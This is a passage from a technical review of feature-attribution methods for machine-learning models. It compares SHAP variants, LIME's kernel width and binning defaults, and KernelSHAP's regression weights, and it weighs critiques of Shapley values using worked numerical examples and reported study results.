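Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of importance. Chen and colleagues reply that each rule is meaningful in its proper setting. The objections show that no single SHAP value is correct for every purpose. They are weaker against an analyst who wants to divide the gap between a prediction and a stated reference, names the rule, and doesn't read the result as advice on what to change.

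### What SHAP software computes

Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP values is conditional, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes that version as standard, but the most common software doesn't use it. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, computes the marginal version. The SHAP package's explainer for linear models can compute either, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses it to compare the two. Aas and colleagues provide conditional values in the R package shapr.

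TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree-based models, has two variants. In the package's releases up to 2025, it uses marginal replacement if the analyst supplies background data. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) also describes TreeSHAP as marginal. Without background data, the package switches to the path-dependent variant, so leaving out one argument changes the rule.

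The path-dependent variant sends the case down each tree, following the branch that fits the case when a split uses a known feature. When the feature is absent, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. These shares reflect some of the relationships between features, but only for features that the tree splits on, and only in the order of its splits.

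Suppose x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1 with equal frequency and match in 90% of cases. Two trees both return x1 for every possible input. Tree A splits only on x1. Tree B splits on x2 first and then on x1 in each branch. A random forest can contain both kinds, because it considers only some of the features at each split. For the case (1, 1), the prediction is 1, the average is 0.5, and the results are:

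| Method | Prediction if only x2 is known | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, either tree | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Path-dependent, tree A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Path-dependent, tree B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Tree A never splits on x2, so knowing x2 doesn't help predict its output. Tree B does split on x2, and 90% of the training cases in its x2 = 1 branch have x1 = 1. The path-dependent values therefore match the marginal rule for tree A and the conditional rule for tree B, although both trees compute the same function.

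Researchers classify this variant differently. Kumar and colleagues list it as conditional, but add that it cannot credit features absent from the trees. Covert and colleagues put it in its own category, the "tree distribution". In the skewed ten-feature simulation by Aas and colleagues, TreeSHAP estimated the conditional values with an error of 1.181, practically the same as KernelSHAP's 1.182. On the drug-use data, Frye and colleagues found that it roughly followed the marginal values, but gave more credit to the most predictive feature and somewhat less to the others. They attribute this to the trees' tendency to split on the most predictive features first.

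## Why LIME and SHAP differ, and what settings and sampling change

LIME and SHAP both explain a single prediction, but they can report different quantities. LIME can report a slope, which measures how the prediction changes as the feature changes near the case. SHAP reports how far the feature's actual value moved the prediction from a reference. The two can differ in size and even in sign.

### Slope and contribution

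If f = x² again and x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the prediction at x = 1 equals the average prediction of 1, so the SHAP value is 0. But the slope there is 2, so raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the prediction from 1 to 1.21.

| x | Prediction | SHAP value | Slope | Slope times distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 3 | −4 | 8 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
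| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

At x = −2, the SHAP value is positive because the prediction is above average, and the slope is negative because a small increase in x would lower the prediction. The slope shows what a small change in x would do, but explaining why the prediction is high requires the SHAP value.

The last column uses the conversion that Selbæk and Hammer apply to LIME. In a linear model with marginal replacement, it gives exactly the SHAP value, but here it doesn't, because it assumes the slope stays the same all the way to the mean. The tangent at x = 1 reaches −1 at x = 0, so the converted contribution is 1 − (−1) = 2. The model actually predicts 0 at x = 0, and its average prediction is 1.

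Some software multiplies the slope by the feature's value instead of its distance from the mean. For the earlier 60-square-metre flat, at 10 dollars per square metre, this gives a contribution of 600 dollars instead of 100. SelfExplainML's software guide *LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation)* describes both options and warns that centring (subtracting the mean) can change the interpretation considerably.

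### The width of LIME's neighbourhood

LIME fits a linear model to artificial cases rather than calculating the slope at a point, so the result depends on where those cases lie and how much weight each one gets. According to the LIME package's documentation, by default it draws numerical features from a normal distribution centred on the mean of the data, not on the case being explained, so only the weights make the explanation local.

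The weights are exp(−D²/(2w²)), where D is the distance from the case and w is the kernel width. (The LIME paper's formula, without the 2, gives the same weights if σ² = 2w².) In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) work out what happens when normally distributed samples receive such weights. The weighted samples are again normal, and their mean lies between the mean of the data and the case. With a data mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a case at x = 1, the weighted mean is

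m = 1/(1 + w²).

If x = m + e, then x² = m² + 2m·e + e². Since e is symmetric around 0, e² is uncorrelated with e and doesn't affect the slope. The slope of the best line for x² is therefore 2m, or 2/(1 + w²), before LIME applies its penalty on large coefficients.

| Kernel width w | Weighted mean of x | LIME's slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

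With normal sampling, LIME's coefficient for a smooth function is the average of the function's slope over the weighted samples. At w = 3, these samples have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.95, so they are distributed almost like the whole dataset, where the average slope of x² is 0.

The package's default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, which gives 0.75 for one column and 3 for 16. If an analyst adds 15 columns that the model ignores, the coefficient of x therefore drops from 1.28 to 0.20. Neither the model nor the case has changed. (This calculation assumes that the analyst has switched off the binning described below.)

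Keeping the width at 0.75 would leave too few useful samples. A formula in the same paper gives the average sample weight at width w, for a case at the mean of all d features, as (w²/(w² + 1))^(d/2). For 16 features and a width of 0.75, this is about 0.0003, so LIME's default 5,000 samples have a total weight of only 1.4. At a width of 3, the total is about 2,150.

The LIME package also has a setting to sample around the case itself, which SLDS-LMU's textbook chapter *LIME and Neighborhood* discusses as an alternative to weighting. For x², this gives the correct slope of 2 at any width because the samples are symmetric around the case. Width can still affect the result for other functions. For f = x³ at x = 0, where the true slope is 0, LIME gives 1.08 at a width of 0.75 and 2.70 at a width of 3.

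### What LIME does by default

The LIME package doesn't return slopes at all unless the analyst changes a setting. By default, it divides numerical features into bins. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyse this version, which works as follows:

1. Cut each feature at its quartiles into four bins.
2. For each artificial case, pick one bin at random for every feature and draw a value from within it.
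3. Recode each feature as 1 if the value is in the same bin as the explained case and 0 otherwise.
4. Give the artificial case a weight of exp(−k/(2w²)), where k is the number of features coded 0.
5. Fit a linear model to the zeros and ones.

The coefficients are closer to contributions than to slopes. The paper's formulas imply that in an additive model, a feature's coefficient is the feature's average effect in the case's own bin minus its average effect in the other bins, regardless of the width.

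For f = x², the quartiles are at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. If the values drawn in each bin follow the data, x² averages 1.86 in the two outer bins and 0.14 in the two inner ones. The coefficient is then 1.14 for any case in an outer bin and −1.14 for any in an inner bin.

| x | SHAP value | Slope | LIME with quartile bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.64 | 1.2 | −1.14 |
| 0.7 | −0.51 | 1.4 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.14 |
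| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.14 |

LIME's attribution changes sign between feature values of 0.6 and 0.7 but is the same at 1 and 2. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that all cases in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Those cases can have different predictions, so LIME's attributions can't add up to the prediction for every case, whereas SHAP values do.

The number of bins can change the coefficient even for a linear model. Suppose f = x, the data are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the case is x = 0.1. With four bins, the case falls in the bin from 0 to 5, which averages 2.5. The other three bins average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33. With five bins, the case falls in the bin from −2 to 2, which averages 0. The other four bins together also average 0, so the coefficient is 0. Garreau and von Luxburg saw this in a ten-feature model, where changing from four bins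 to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

They object that this erases a meaningful feature, which is fair if the reader wants to know whether the model uses the feature. But 0 is the better answer for the feature's contribution, since the SHAP value is 0.1. The four-bin version makes the case look more unusual than it is.

Default LIME is also less local than its name suggests. With the documented width of 0.75·√d, an artificial case that differs from the original in all d features gets a weight of exp(−1/1.125), or 41% of the maximum. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d), which would make the weight 51%. DIANNA's *lime_tabular*, a wrapper around LIME, sets the width to 25 by default, which makes the weights practically equal unless there are hundreds of features.

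In models with interactions, LIME's kernel width affects the coefficients even when features are binned. When Garreau and von Luxburg varied the width for a non-linear model of wine data, one coefficient changed sign. Their earlier paper studied a version of LIME that binned the features but calculated the sample weights from the original values. In that version, the width affected the coefficients even for a linear model. For the model 10·x1 − 10·x2, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1 at a width of 1, and the second was zero at a width of 0.53.

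### KernelSHAP as a weighted regression

Like LIME, KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear model to predictions for artificial cases. The SHAP package's documentation describes KernelSHAP's results as both Shapley values and coefficients of a local linear regression. Each input to the regression is 1 if a feature keeps its value from the case being explained and 0 if it takes values from the background data.

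For a set of s features out of d, Lundberg and Lee's weight is

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)],

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, sets of one or three have a weight of 1/4 and sets of two have 1/8. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fitted model must match the average prediction and the actual prediction exactly. LIME's weights instead fall steadily as the artificial case becomes less like the original, and its model doesn't have to match either prediction.

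The earlier rent example shows the effect. The prediction was 1,000 dollars with neither feature known, 1,060 with only the area known, 1,020 with only the district known, and 1,100 with both. KernelSHAP must give the two features a total of 100. If area gets a, district gets 100 − a. The two remaining predictions have equal weights, so the regression minimises

(60 − a)² + (20 − (100 − a))²,

which gives a = 70. District therefore gets 30, as in the calculation with Shapley's formula.

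Suppose LIME fits a line to the same four predictions, with each combination equally common. Each prediction's weight is 1 if both features are known, q if one is known and q² if neither is, where q depends on the width. The coefficients are then 60 + 20/(1 + q) for area and 20 + 20/(1 + q) for district.

| Weights | Area | District | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| LIME, very wide | 70 | 30 | 100 |
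| LIME, default width | 72 | 32 | 104 |
| LIME, very narrow | 80 | 40 | 120 |

As LIME's neighbourhood narrows, its coefficients move from SHAP's equal split of the interaction towards the full effects, which count the whole interaction once for each feature. LIME matches SHAP exactly in the wide case only because there are two features. For a three-way interaction, SHAP gives each feature a third, while LIME with equal weights gives each a quarter.

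An analyst who wants LIME and SHAP to agree would therefore have to match their replacement values, input coding and weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats both LIME's distribution of artificial cases and SHAP's value function as assumptions that studies should report.

Both packages may also leave features out. LIME shows at most ten by default. KernelSHAP in the SHAP package has also kept only ten since version 0.47, while older versions used a different selection rule. With 20 features, each tool therefore assigns no attribution to at least ten, and the two tools may drop different ones.

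### Random samples and shuffles

Sampling noise can change a ranking even if the tool, its settings and the model stay the same. Suppose the model f = 1.05·x1 + x2 predicts the outcome exactly, and the features are independent and equal to −1 or 1. The expected permutation importance is 2.2 for x1 and 2.0 for x2. With 100 cases, a single shuffle gives each score a standard error of about 0.2, so x2 ranks first about a quarter of the time. Averaging 30 shuffles reduces the standard error to about 0.04, and the ranking almost never reverses.

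LIME's coefficients also stabilize as the number of artificial cases grows. Garreau and von Luxburg prove this for the default version, but their bound requires far more artificial cases when the width is small or there are many features. They recommend using as many as possible.

KernelSHAP uses predictions for sets of features, and 12 features have 4,096 possible sets. By default, the SHAP package evaluates 2,048 sets plus two for each feature, which is enough to cover every set for up to 11 features. With more features, it samples the sets. The R package *kernelshap* calculates exact values for up to eight features by default and combines exact calculation with sampling beyond that. In both packages, exact values are exact only for the chosen background data, so a different sample of background cases would still change them.

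Drawing more samples reduces the noise in LIME and SHAP estimates but doesn't remove the difference between them. For x² at x = 1, LIME's slope with its width set to 3 approaches 0.20 as the number of samples grows, while the SHAP value stays at 0.

### The number of ALE intervals

An ALE curve depends on the number of intervals, even though ALE doesn't sample at random. For f = x² on data from −1 to 1, a single interval gives a flat curve because the predictions at its two edges are equal. Two intervals give a V that falls by 1 and then rises by 1. More intervals bring the curve closer to the true parabola.

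With many intervals, however, each contains few cases, and the curve can become bumpy. In the earlier model f = x1 + 1.5·x2·x3, the ALE curve for x2 should be flat, but the slope for each case is 1.5·x3. With 1,000 cases, the average slope in an interval has a standard error of 0.15 if there are ten intervals and 0.47 if there are 100. These bumps move when the analyst changes the number of intervals or uses a different sample. A partial dependence curve with a coarse grid can miss bends between its grid points, although each point on the grid is correct.

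### Feature encoding

Models usually need numeric inputs, so analysts often convert a category such as occupation into several columns. If the tool treats each column as a separate feature, it divides the credit for occupation among them.

When a characteristic is split across several columns, their SHAP values can be added up if the model is additive. Software from the company Seldon has an option to do this. If the model has interactions, the sum can differ from the value that the characteristic would get as a single feature.

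Suppose two columns, u and v, encode four occupations as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a third column, h, is 1 for full-time work. The model returns u·v·h, so the prediction is 1 only for full-time workers in the last occupation. We explain this prediction with 0 in all three columns as the reference:

| Features | Occupation | Full-time work |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation as one feature | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Occupation as two columns, added up | 2/3 | 1/3 |

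Splitting a category such as occupation into separate yes-or-no columns can also create impossible cases. If LIME changes these columns independently, some artificial people have two occupations and others have none. Permutation importance can create the same cases when the analyst shuffles one of the columns alone. Shuffling all the occupation columns together avoids this problem.

### Probability and log-odds

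A classifier's output can be a probability or its log-odds, and a model may be additive on one scale but not the other. For example, suppose x1 and x2 are independent, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the log-odds are −4 + 2·x1 + 2·x2.

| x1 | x2 | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

Changing x1 from 0 to 1 always adds 2 to the log-odds, so there is no interaction on that scale. The same change adds 0.101 to the probability if x2 is 0 and 0.381 if x2 is 1. The model therefore has an interaction on the probability scale, although nobody has changed it. The SHAP values differ accordingly:

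| Case | Scale | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | log-odds | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | probability | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| (1, 0) | log-odds | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | probability | 0.086 | −0.155 |

In the case (1, 0), the features are equally important and cancel out on the log-odds scale, so the prediction equals the average. On the probability scale, x2 clearly ranks first and the prediction is below average. A reader who compares the two explanations will see a conflict caused only by the difference in scale. The earlier result that partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance must agree on additive models would apply to this model's log-odds but not to its probabilities.

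Default settings can cause this mismatch. According to the SHAP package's documentation, its tree explainer by default explains log-odds for XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers, but probabilities for random forests from the Python library scikit-learn. LIME normally explains a classifier's probabilities. An analyst who applies both tools to an XGBoost classifier with default settings therefore explains two different outputs. The SHAP package can explain XGBoost's probabilities, but only with marginal replacement.

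### An experiment with binned ages

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Parv Patel measured how grouping ages into bins changes explanations and compared the effect with sampling noise. Patel trained a random forest on census data to predict who earned more than 50,000 dollars, then kept the forest fixed. Patel divided ages into 3, 5 or 10 bins, with either equal widths or equal numbers of people, and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of its bin. With three bins of equal width, for example, everyone under about 41 was assigned an age of 29.2.

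The study used three runs of KernelSHAP and five of LIME to explain the predictions for the same 120 people before and after binning. LIME's own binning was switched off, as it would otherwise have grouped the original ages too. Each tool's noise floor is the median difference between its runs on the unchanged data with different random seeds. In the table below, a value above 1 means that binning changed the attribution of age by more than the noise floor.

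| Bins | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 |

Binning changed KernelSHAP's attributions by more than the noise floor in all six conditions, but LIME's in only two. Binning could still have affected LIME where the ratio of the change to the noise floor was below 1. The study could detect these smaller changes because it used the same random seeds before and after binning, but a user comparing two ordinary LIME runs could not have distinguished them from noise.

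As shares of the total attribution, KernelSHAP's changes were 3.0 to 14.1 times as large as LIME's. LIME varied more between runs, with a spread 2.5 to 4.6 times that of KernelSHAP. But each KernelSHAP explanation used 60,000 combinations (1,500 sets of features, each combined with 40 background cases), while LIME used 5,000 artificial cases. If LIME's spread shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, using 12 times as many would reduce it by a factor of about 3.5, enough to close most or all of the gap. The figures describe the tools at these settings and don't show that LIME is inherently noisier.

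Feature rankings barely changed after binning. The median correlation between the rankings before and after was at least 0.979 for both tools, and the top three features were typically the same. The model's predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. Yet in every condition, at least 45% of people had a large change in the SHAP value for age but no change in predicted class. An unchanged predicted class is therefore poor evidence that the attributions have stayed the same.

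For KernelSHAP, the study proves that adding a binning step in front of the model is equivalent to binning the case and the background data and then explaining the original model. So the changes in SHAP values partly reflect the model's different inputs, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of the explanation method.

The study offers three accounts of why KernelSHAP responded more than LIME, and its design can't separate them:

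- **Definition:** SHAP values must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, so any change in that gap has to appear in the attributions. LIME's intercept can absorb it.
- **Structure:** Binning turns the model's response to age into steps. LIME fits a straight line across several of them using the original ages, which may smooth them out.
- **Noise:** LIME may respond as strongly as KernelSHAP, but its greater variation between runs hides the response.

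Changes in the attribution for age correlated with changes in the predicted probability at 0.42 to 0.76 for KernelSHAP and about 0.10 for LIME, which fits the first account.

The study proposes testing the second account, that LIME smooths out the steps, by narrowing LIME's kernel. If that account is right, LIME's response should grow once the neighbourhood is narrower than a bin. Some smoothing is likely at the default width, which would be 2.6 standard deviations for the study's 12 features and would cover most of the range of ages. A narrower kernel would make LIME noisier, so the test would need many more artificial cases.

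## Whether disagreement shows that an explanation is wrong

When two tools disagree about a model, it is natural to conclude that one of them must be wrong. The argument has three premises:

1. The tools answer the same question about the same model.
2. The question has only one right answer.
3. The tools' answers conflict.

The conclusion follows if all three are true, but the first two are often false. The third is the easiest to check, although rankings can appear to conflict just because two nearly equal scores have swapped places.

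### Do the tools answer the same question?

Sarpong and Commey argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the question of which method is correct is "usually ill-posed", because each method defines importance through its own assumptions. On this view, a SHAP value of 0 and a slope of 2 for f = x² at x = 1 are both facts about the same model, and an analyst chooses between them based on what they want to find out.

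The first premise holds when two programs are supposed to compute the same quantity. Once the analyst has fixed the model, the output, the case, the background data and the replacement rule, each feature has only one correct SHAP value. If two programs return 3 and 5 for the same feature, at least one is wrong, because of sampling noise or a programming mistake.

Selbæk and Hammer found two mistakes of this kind. In regression mode, the LIME package stores its coefficients twice, with opposite signs, and reading the wrong copy reverses every explanation. The other mistake is to treat TreeSHAP's attributions for a scikit-learn classifier as log-odds when they are probabilities, so they don't add up to the right total. An analyst can catch both mistakes without a second tool. Selbæk and Hammer test LIME on a model whose output is known to rise with one feature and check that the feature's coefficient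 is positive.

It can be hard to tell whether two programs are estimating the same quantity. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the SHAP package with exact Shapley values for models with yes-or-no features, and found that the two rankings of features almost never matched. They conclude that the package is flawed, but they calculated the exact values by assuming that every combination of inputs is equally common, so the comparison is fair only if SHAP's background data have that distribution too.

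### Does the question have one right answer?

A question such as "which features matter near this case?" is too vague to have a single answer. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows this for eight local methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP. It describes each method as fitting a linear model to f by minimising the average loss over a neighbourhood of the case. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss function.

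Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case loss over all inputs that any linear model can achieve when approximating f. However well an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its worst-case loss is at least d.

For example, let f = x² for x between −1 and 1, and measure loss by absolute error. The best single line is the constant 0.5, which is off by 0.5 at −1, 0 and 1, so d = 0.5. A line fitted very close to x = 1 is 2x − 1, which is almost exact there but gives −3 instead of 1 at x = −1. A line fitted close to x = −1 has the opposite slope and fails near x = 1.

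The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. If no line fits f everywhere, the second neighbourhood only has to include a place where the chosen line fails, and that neighbourhood may contain no cases that a user cares about. The theorem also doesn't make all explanations equally good. The analyst's choice of neighbourhood and loss function determines which explanation is best. For example, a line with slope 5 is a bad description of x² near x = 1.

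So if the analyst makes the question precise enough to have one answer, the second premise becomes true. But usually only one of the tools addresses that question, which makes the first premise false.

Han and colleagues also propose ruling out methods that don't return f's coefficients when f is itself linear. They tested this on a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 features. Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad returned the coefficients, while LIME and KernelSHAP returned each coefficient times the feature's value. For continuous features, they therefore recommend gradient methods or a simplified LIME that samples around the case. But a coefficient times a value is the feature's contribution relative to a reference of zero, which was the replacement value in their versions of LIME and KernelSHAP. The test favours methods that report slopes and doesn't show that the contributions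 are wrong.

Another of their experiments shows that the design of a test can determine which method does best. For a neural network trained on the same data, they altered the features that each method rated least important. If a method is good, altering those features should barely change the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP and the other methods that report contributions did best when the features were replaced with zero, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradient did best when random noise was added instead.

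### A logical test of relevance

Some critics argue that certain attributions are wrong regardless of what the analyst meant to ask. Huang and Marques-Silva argue this about SHAP using the logical criterion mentioned earlier, which counts a feature as relevant only if it belongs to a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction.

In one of their examples, three features are each 0 or 1, and all eight combinations are equally common. The model returns x2 if x1 = 1 and x3 if x1 = 0. For the case (1, 0, 1), it returns 0. The values x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 are the only minimal set that guarantees this result, so x3 is irrelevant. The average predictions for each set of known features are:

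| Known features | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| x1 | 0.5 |
| x2 | 0.25 |
| x3 | 0.75 |
| x1 and x2 | 0 |
| x1 and x3 | 0.5 |
| x2 and x3 | 0.5 |
| all three | 0 |

Shapley's formula gives −0.25 to x1, −0.375 to x2 and +0.125 to x3. The irrelevant feature, x3, gets a positive value because it raises the average prediction when it is added before x1, while the model could still return x3.

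Here x3 at least has the smallest attribution. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that the order can also be wrong, for yes-or-no functions of any number of variables. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes a recipe for such counterexamples, which is to change the model's output in regions that have no bearing on the prediction. Those regions still affect the averages that SHAP uses. We can apply the recipe to two features, again with all combinations equally common:

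| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 = 0 | 4 | 0 |

For the case (1, 1), x1 = 1 alone guarantees the prediction of 1, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not. The average prediction is 1.5 overall, 1 when x1 = 1, and 0.5 when x2 = 1. If x1 comes first, it contributes −0.5 and x2 contributes 0. If x2 comes first, it contributes −1 and x1 contributes +0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives SHAP values of 0 for x1 and −0.5 for x2, the reverse of what the logical criterion requires. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) gives further counterexamples.

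*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed" and suggests that the formula counts sets of features it should leave out. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) is less critical and repairs the scores by changing the value function. To see how this can help, let v(S) be 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. Shapley's formula then gives 1 to x1 and 0 to x2 in the two-feature example, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in the three-feature example.

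This repair supports an objection that *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) anticipates, that the counterexamples depend on one of several definitions of Shapley values. The paper responds that the definition is well established, which is true of Shapley values based on average predictions. But if a new value function removes the problem, the fault lies in the original value function rather than in Shapley's formula.

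Another reply is that the ordinary SHAP values in these examples are correct but measure something different. They divide the gap between the prediction and the average prediction among the features, while the logical criterion identifies which feature values guarantee the prediction. In the two-feature example, knowing x1 = 1 lowers the expected prediction if we know nothing else and raises it by the same amount if we already know x2 = 1. x1's SHAP value is the average of these two effects, which is zero.

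The criterion also has weaknesses. It covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones, so it can depend on extrapolation just as marginal replacement does. It also ignores the size of an effect. In the model f = x1 + 0.001·x2, with continuous features, neither value alone guarantees the exact prediction, so the criterion treats both features as equally relevant. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* handles numerical outputs by requiring only a similar prediction, but then relevance depends on how similar the prediction has to be.

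The critics are nonetheless right that people often misread SHAP values. Someone who sees a value of 0 for x1 may conclude that x1 makes no difference to the prediction. That conclusion is false, even though the SHAP value is correct, because changing x1 from 1 to 0 changes the prediction from 1 to 0. People could make this mistake even if SHAP were the only tool, so disagreement between tools is neither necessary nor sufficient to reveal it.

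### What a complete attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general limit for methods that are complete and linear in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024). A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sums of its attributions for each model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

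For moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, such methods may do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. For example, they can fail to show whether a prediction would rise or fall if a feature increased slightly.

Two models with a single feature show why. Both consist of straight lines between these points:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
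| f | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| g | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the background cases are at x = 0 and half at x = 4, so both models have an average prediction of 0. At x = 2 both predict 1, but f is rising there and g is falling. Since x is the only feature, every complete method that uses this average as its reference must still give x an attribution of 1 in both models.

A user who sees only the attribution has to give the same verdict on both models. "Rising" is right only for f, and "falling" is right only for g. Whatever rule the user follows, the success rates for the two models add up to 1, as they do for a coin toss, which is right half of the time for each.

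The result depends on how little the user knows about the model. If the user knew that the model was linear, a SHAP value of 6 for a feature 3 units above its mean would imply a slope of 2. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) studies how much a user learns from an explanation, given what the user already knows about the model. Common explanations are uninformative if the user assumes little or nothing about the model, but become informative if the user can assume that it is simple or robust. The impossibility theorems are also about the worst case. They show that SHAP values alone can't rule out a model for which the values are misleading, but not that the values are useless for a typical model.

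Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then evaluating the model directly. In the example, one more prediction at x = 2.1 is enough to distinguish f from g, because f returns 1.1 and g returns 0.9.

These theorems establish a limit that complete and linear methods share. They don't prove that disagreement among methods is mathematically unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey cite them as proof of that. In the example, all complete methods with the same reference give an attribution of 1, and none of them determines the direction. One of the theorems likewise relies on models for which every complete and linear method gives the same score.

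LIME is not complete, so the theorems do not apply to it. With a narrow neighbourhood centred on x = 2, it would give a slope of 1 for f and −1 for g. LIME and SHAP would then have opposite signs for g, and both would be right, as with the slope and the SHAP value of x² at x = −2.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, we should be able to reconstruct the model's predictions from it. Selbæk and Hammer used this idea to compare partial dependence, ALE, SHAP and LIME. For each new case, they added the values of the feature curves, centred on zero, to the average prediction. They scored each method by R², the share of the variance in the model's predictions that this sum reproduces. A score of 1 means the sum matches the predictions exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always giving the average.

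The earlier rent model with two sizes of flat and two districts shows how the test works. The average rent is 1,000 dollars, and the partial dependence curves are ±60 for size and ±20 for district. The rebuilt rents are as follows:

| Flat | Model | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Large, central | 1,100 | 1,080 |
| Large, outlying | 1,020 | 1,040 |
| Small, central | 940 | 960 |
| Small, outlying | 940 | 920 |

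Every error is 20 dollars, so the average squared error is 400. The variance of the model's predictions is 4,400, and R² is 1 − 400/4,400, or 0.91. The remaining 9% of the variance comes from the interaction between size and district, which no sum of separate curves can reproduce. SHAP would have the same R² here, because averaging the SHAP values for each size and district gives the same curves.

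Selbæk and Hammer ran the test on 13 real datasets with random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. They split each dataset at random 20 times, using three quarters of the cases for training and the rest for scoring. They then repeated the scoring after multiplying each curve by a constant, chosen to fit the model's predictions on the training data. The average scores were:

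| Tool | Curves as given | Curves rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

SHAP led partial dependence by 0.096 before rescaling and was ahead on 12 of the 13 datasets. The difference of 0.011 between ALE and partial dependence was too small to distinguish from chance. LIME gained most from rescaling because its penalty on large coefficients shrinks the slopes. An analyst who looked only at the first column would therefore underrate how well LIME captures the shape of each effect.

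Rescaling also reduced SHAP's lead over partial dependence to 0.018, so most of the original gap came from the size of the curves, not their shape.

Two checks support the test. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, every tool's score fell below zero, so the test responds to what the curves contain. They also built curves without an explanation tool, by averaging the model's predictions for cases with similar feature values, as in an M-plot. After rescaling, these curves scored 0.781. Partial dependence, ALE and SHAP scored higher, but LIME scored lower, at 0.762, so on this measure its curves were no more informative than a simple average of the predictions.

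On five synthetic designs with independent features, the ranking reversed, and partial dependence beat SHAP every time, by an average of 0.005. Selbæk and Hammer prove that with independent features, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible additive summary of a model, so SHAP can at most equal it, and estimation noise puts SHAP slightly behind. They conclude that feature dependence alone determines the ranking. That is plausible, but the real and synthetic datasets also differed in other ways.

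Dependence between features can produce such a gap, as in the product model f = x1·x2 from the section on correlated features. With a correlation of r = 0.9, both partial dependence curves are flat, so partial dependence scores 0. The ALE curves are r(x1² − 1)/2 and r(x2² − 1)/2, and averaging marginal SHAP values over cases with the same feature value gives the same two curves. The predictions have variance 1 + r² = 1.81, and subtracting the sum of the two curves leaves a variance of (1 − r²)² = 0.036, so ALE and SHAP both score 0.98.

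Yet the flat partial dependence curve is a correct average over all cases. It scores badly because the test measures how well a tool's curves, added together, predict the model's behaviour on realistic cases, in which x1 and x2 go together. A tool can score badly on this test even if it computed its own quantity correctly.

The test also can't measure how well a tool describes interactions, since it only adds up separate curves. For SHAP and LIME, it discards any differences between cases with the same feature value. An explanation that spread its information over 40 features could score well and still be useless to a reader. Selbæk and Hammer didn't check how the number of bins affected the SHAP and LIME curves. They also excluded one dataset because partial dependence did so badly there with a support vector machine that the result dominated the averages, so the reported averages understate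 how badly partial dependence can do.

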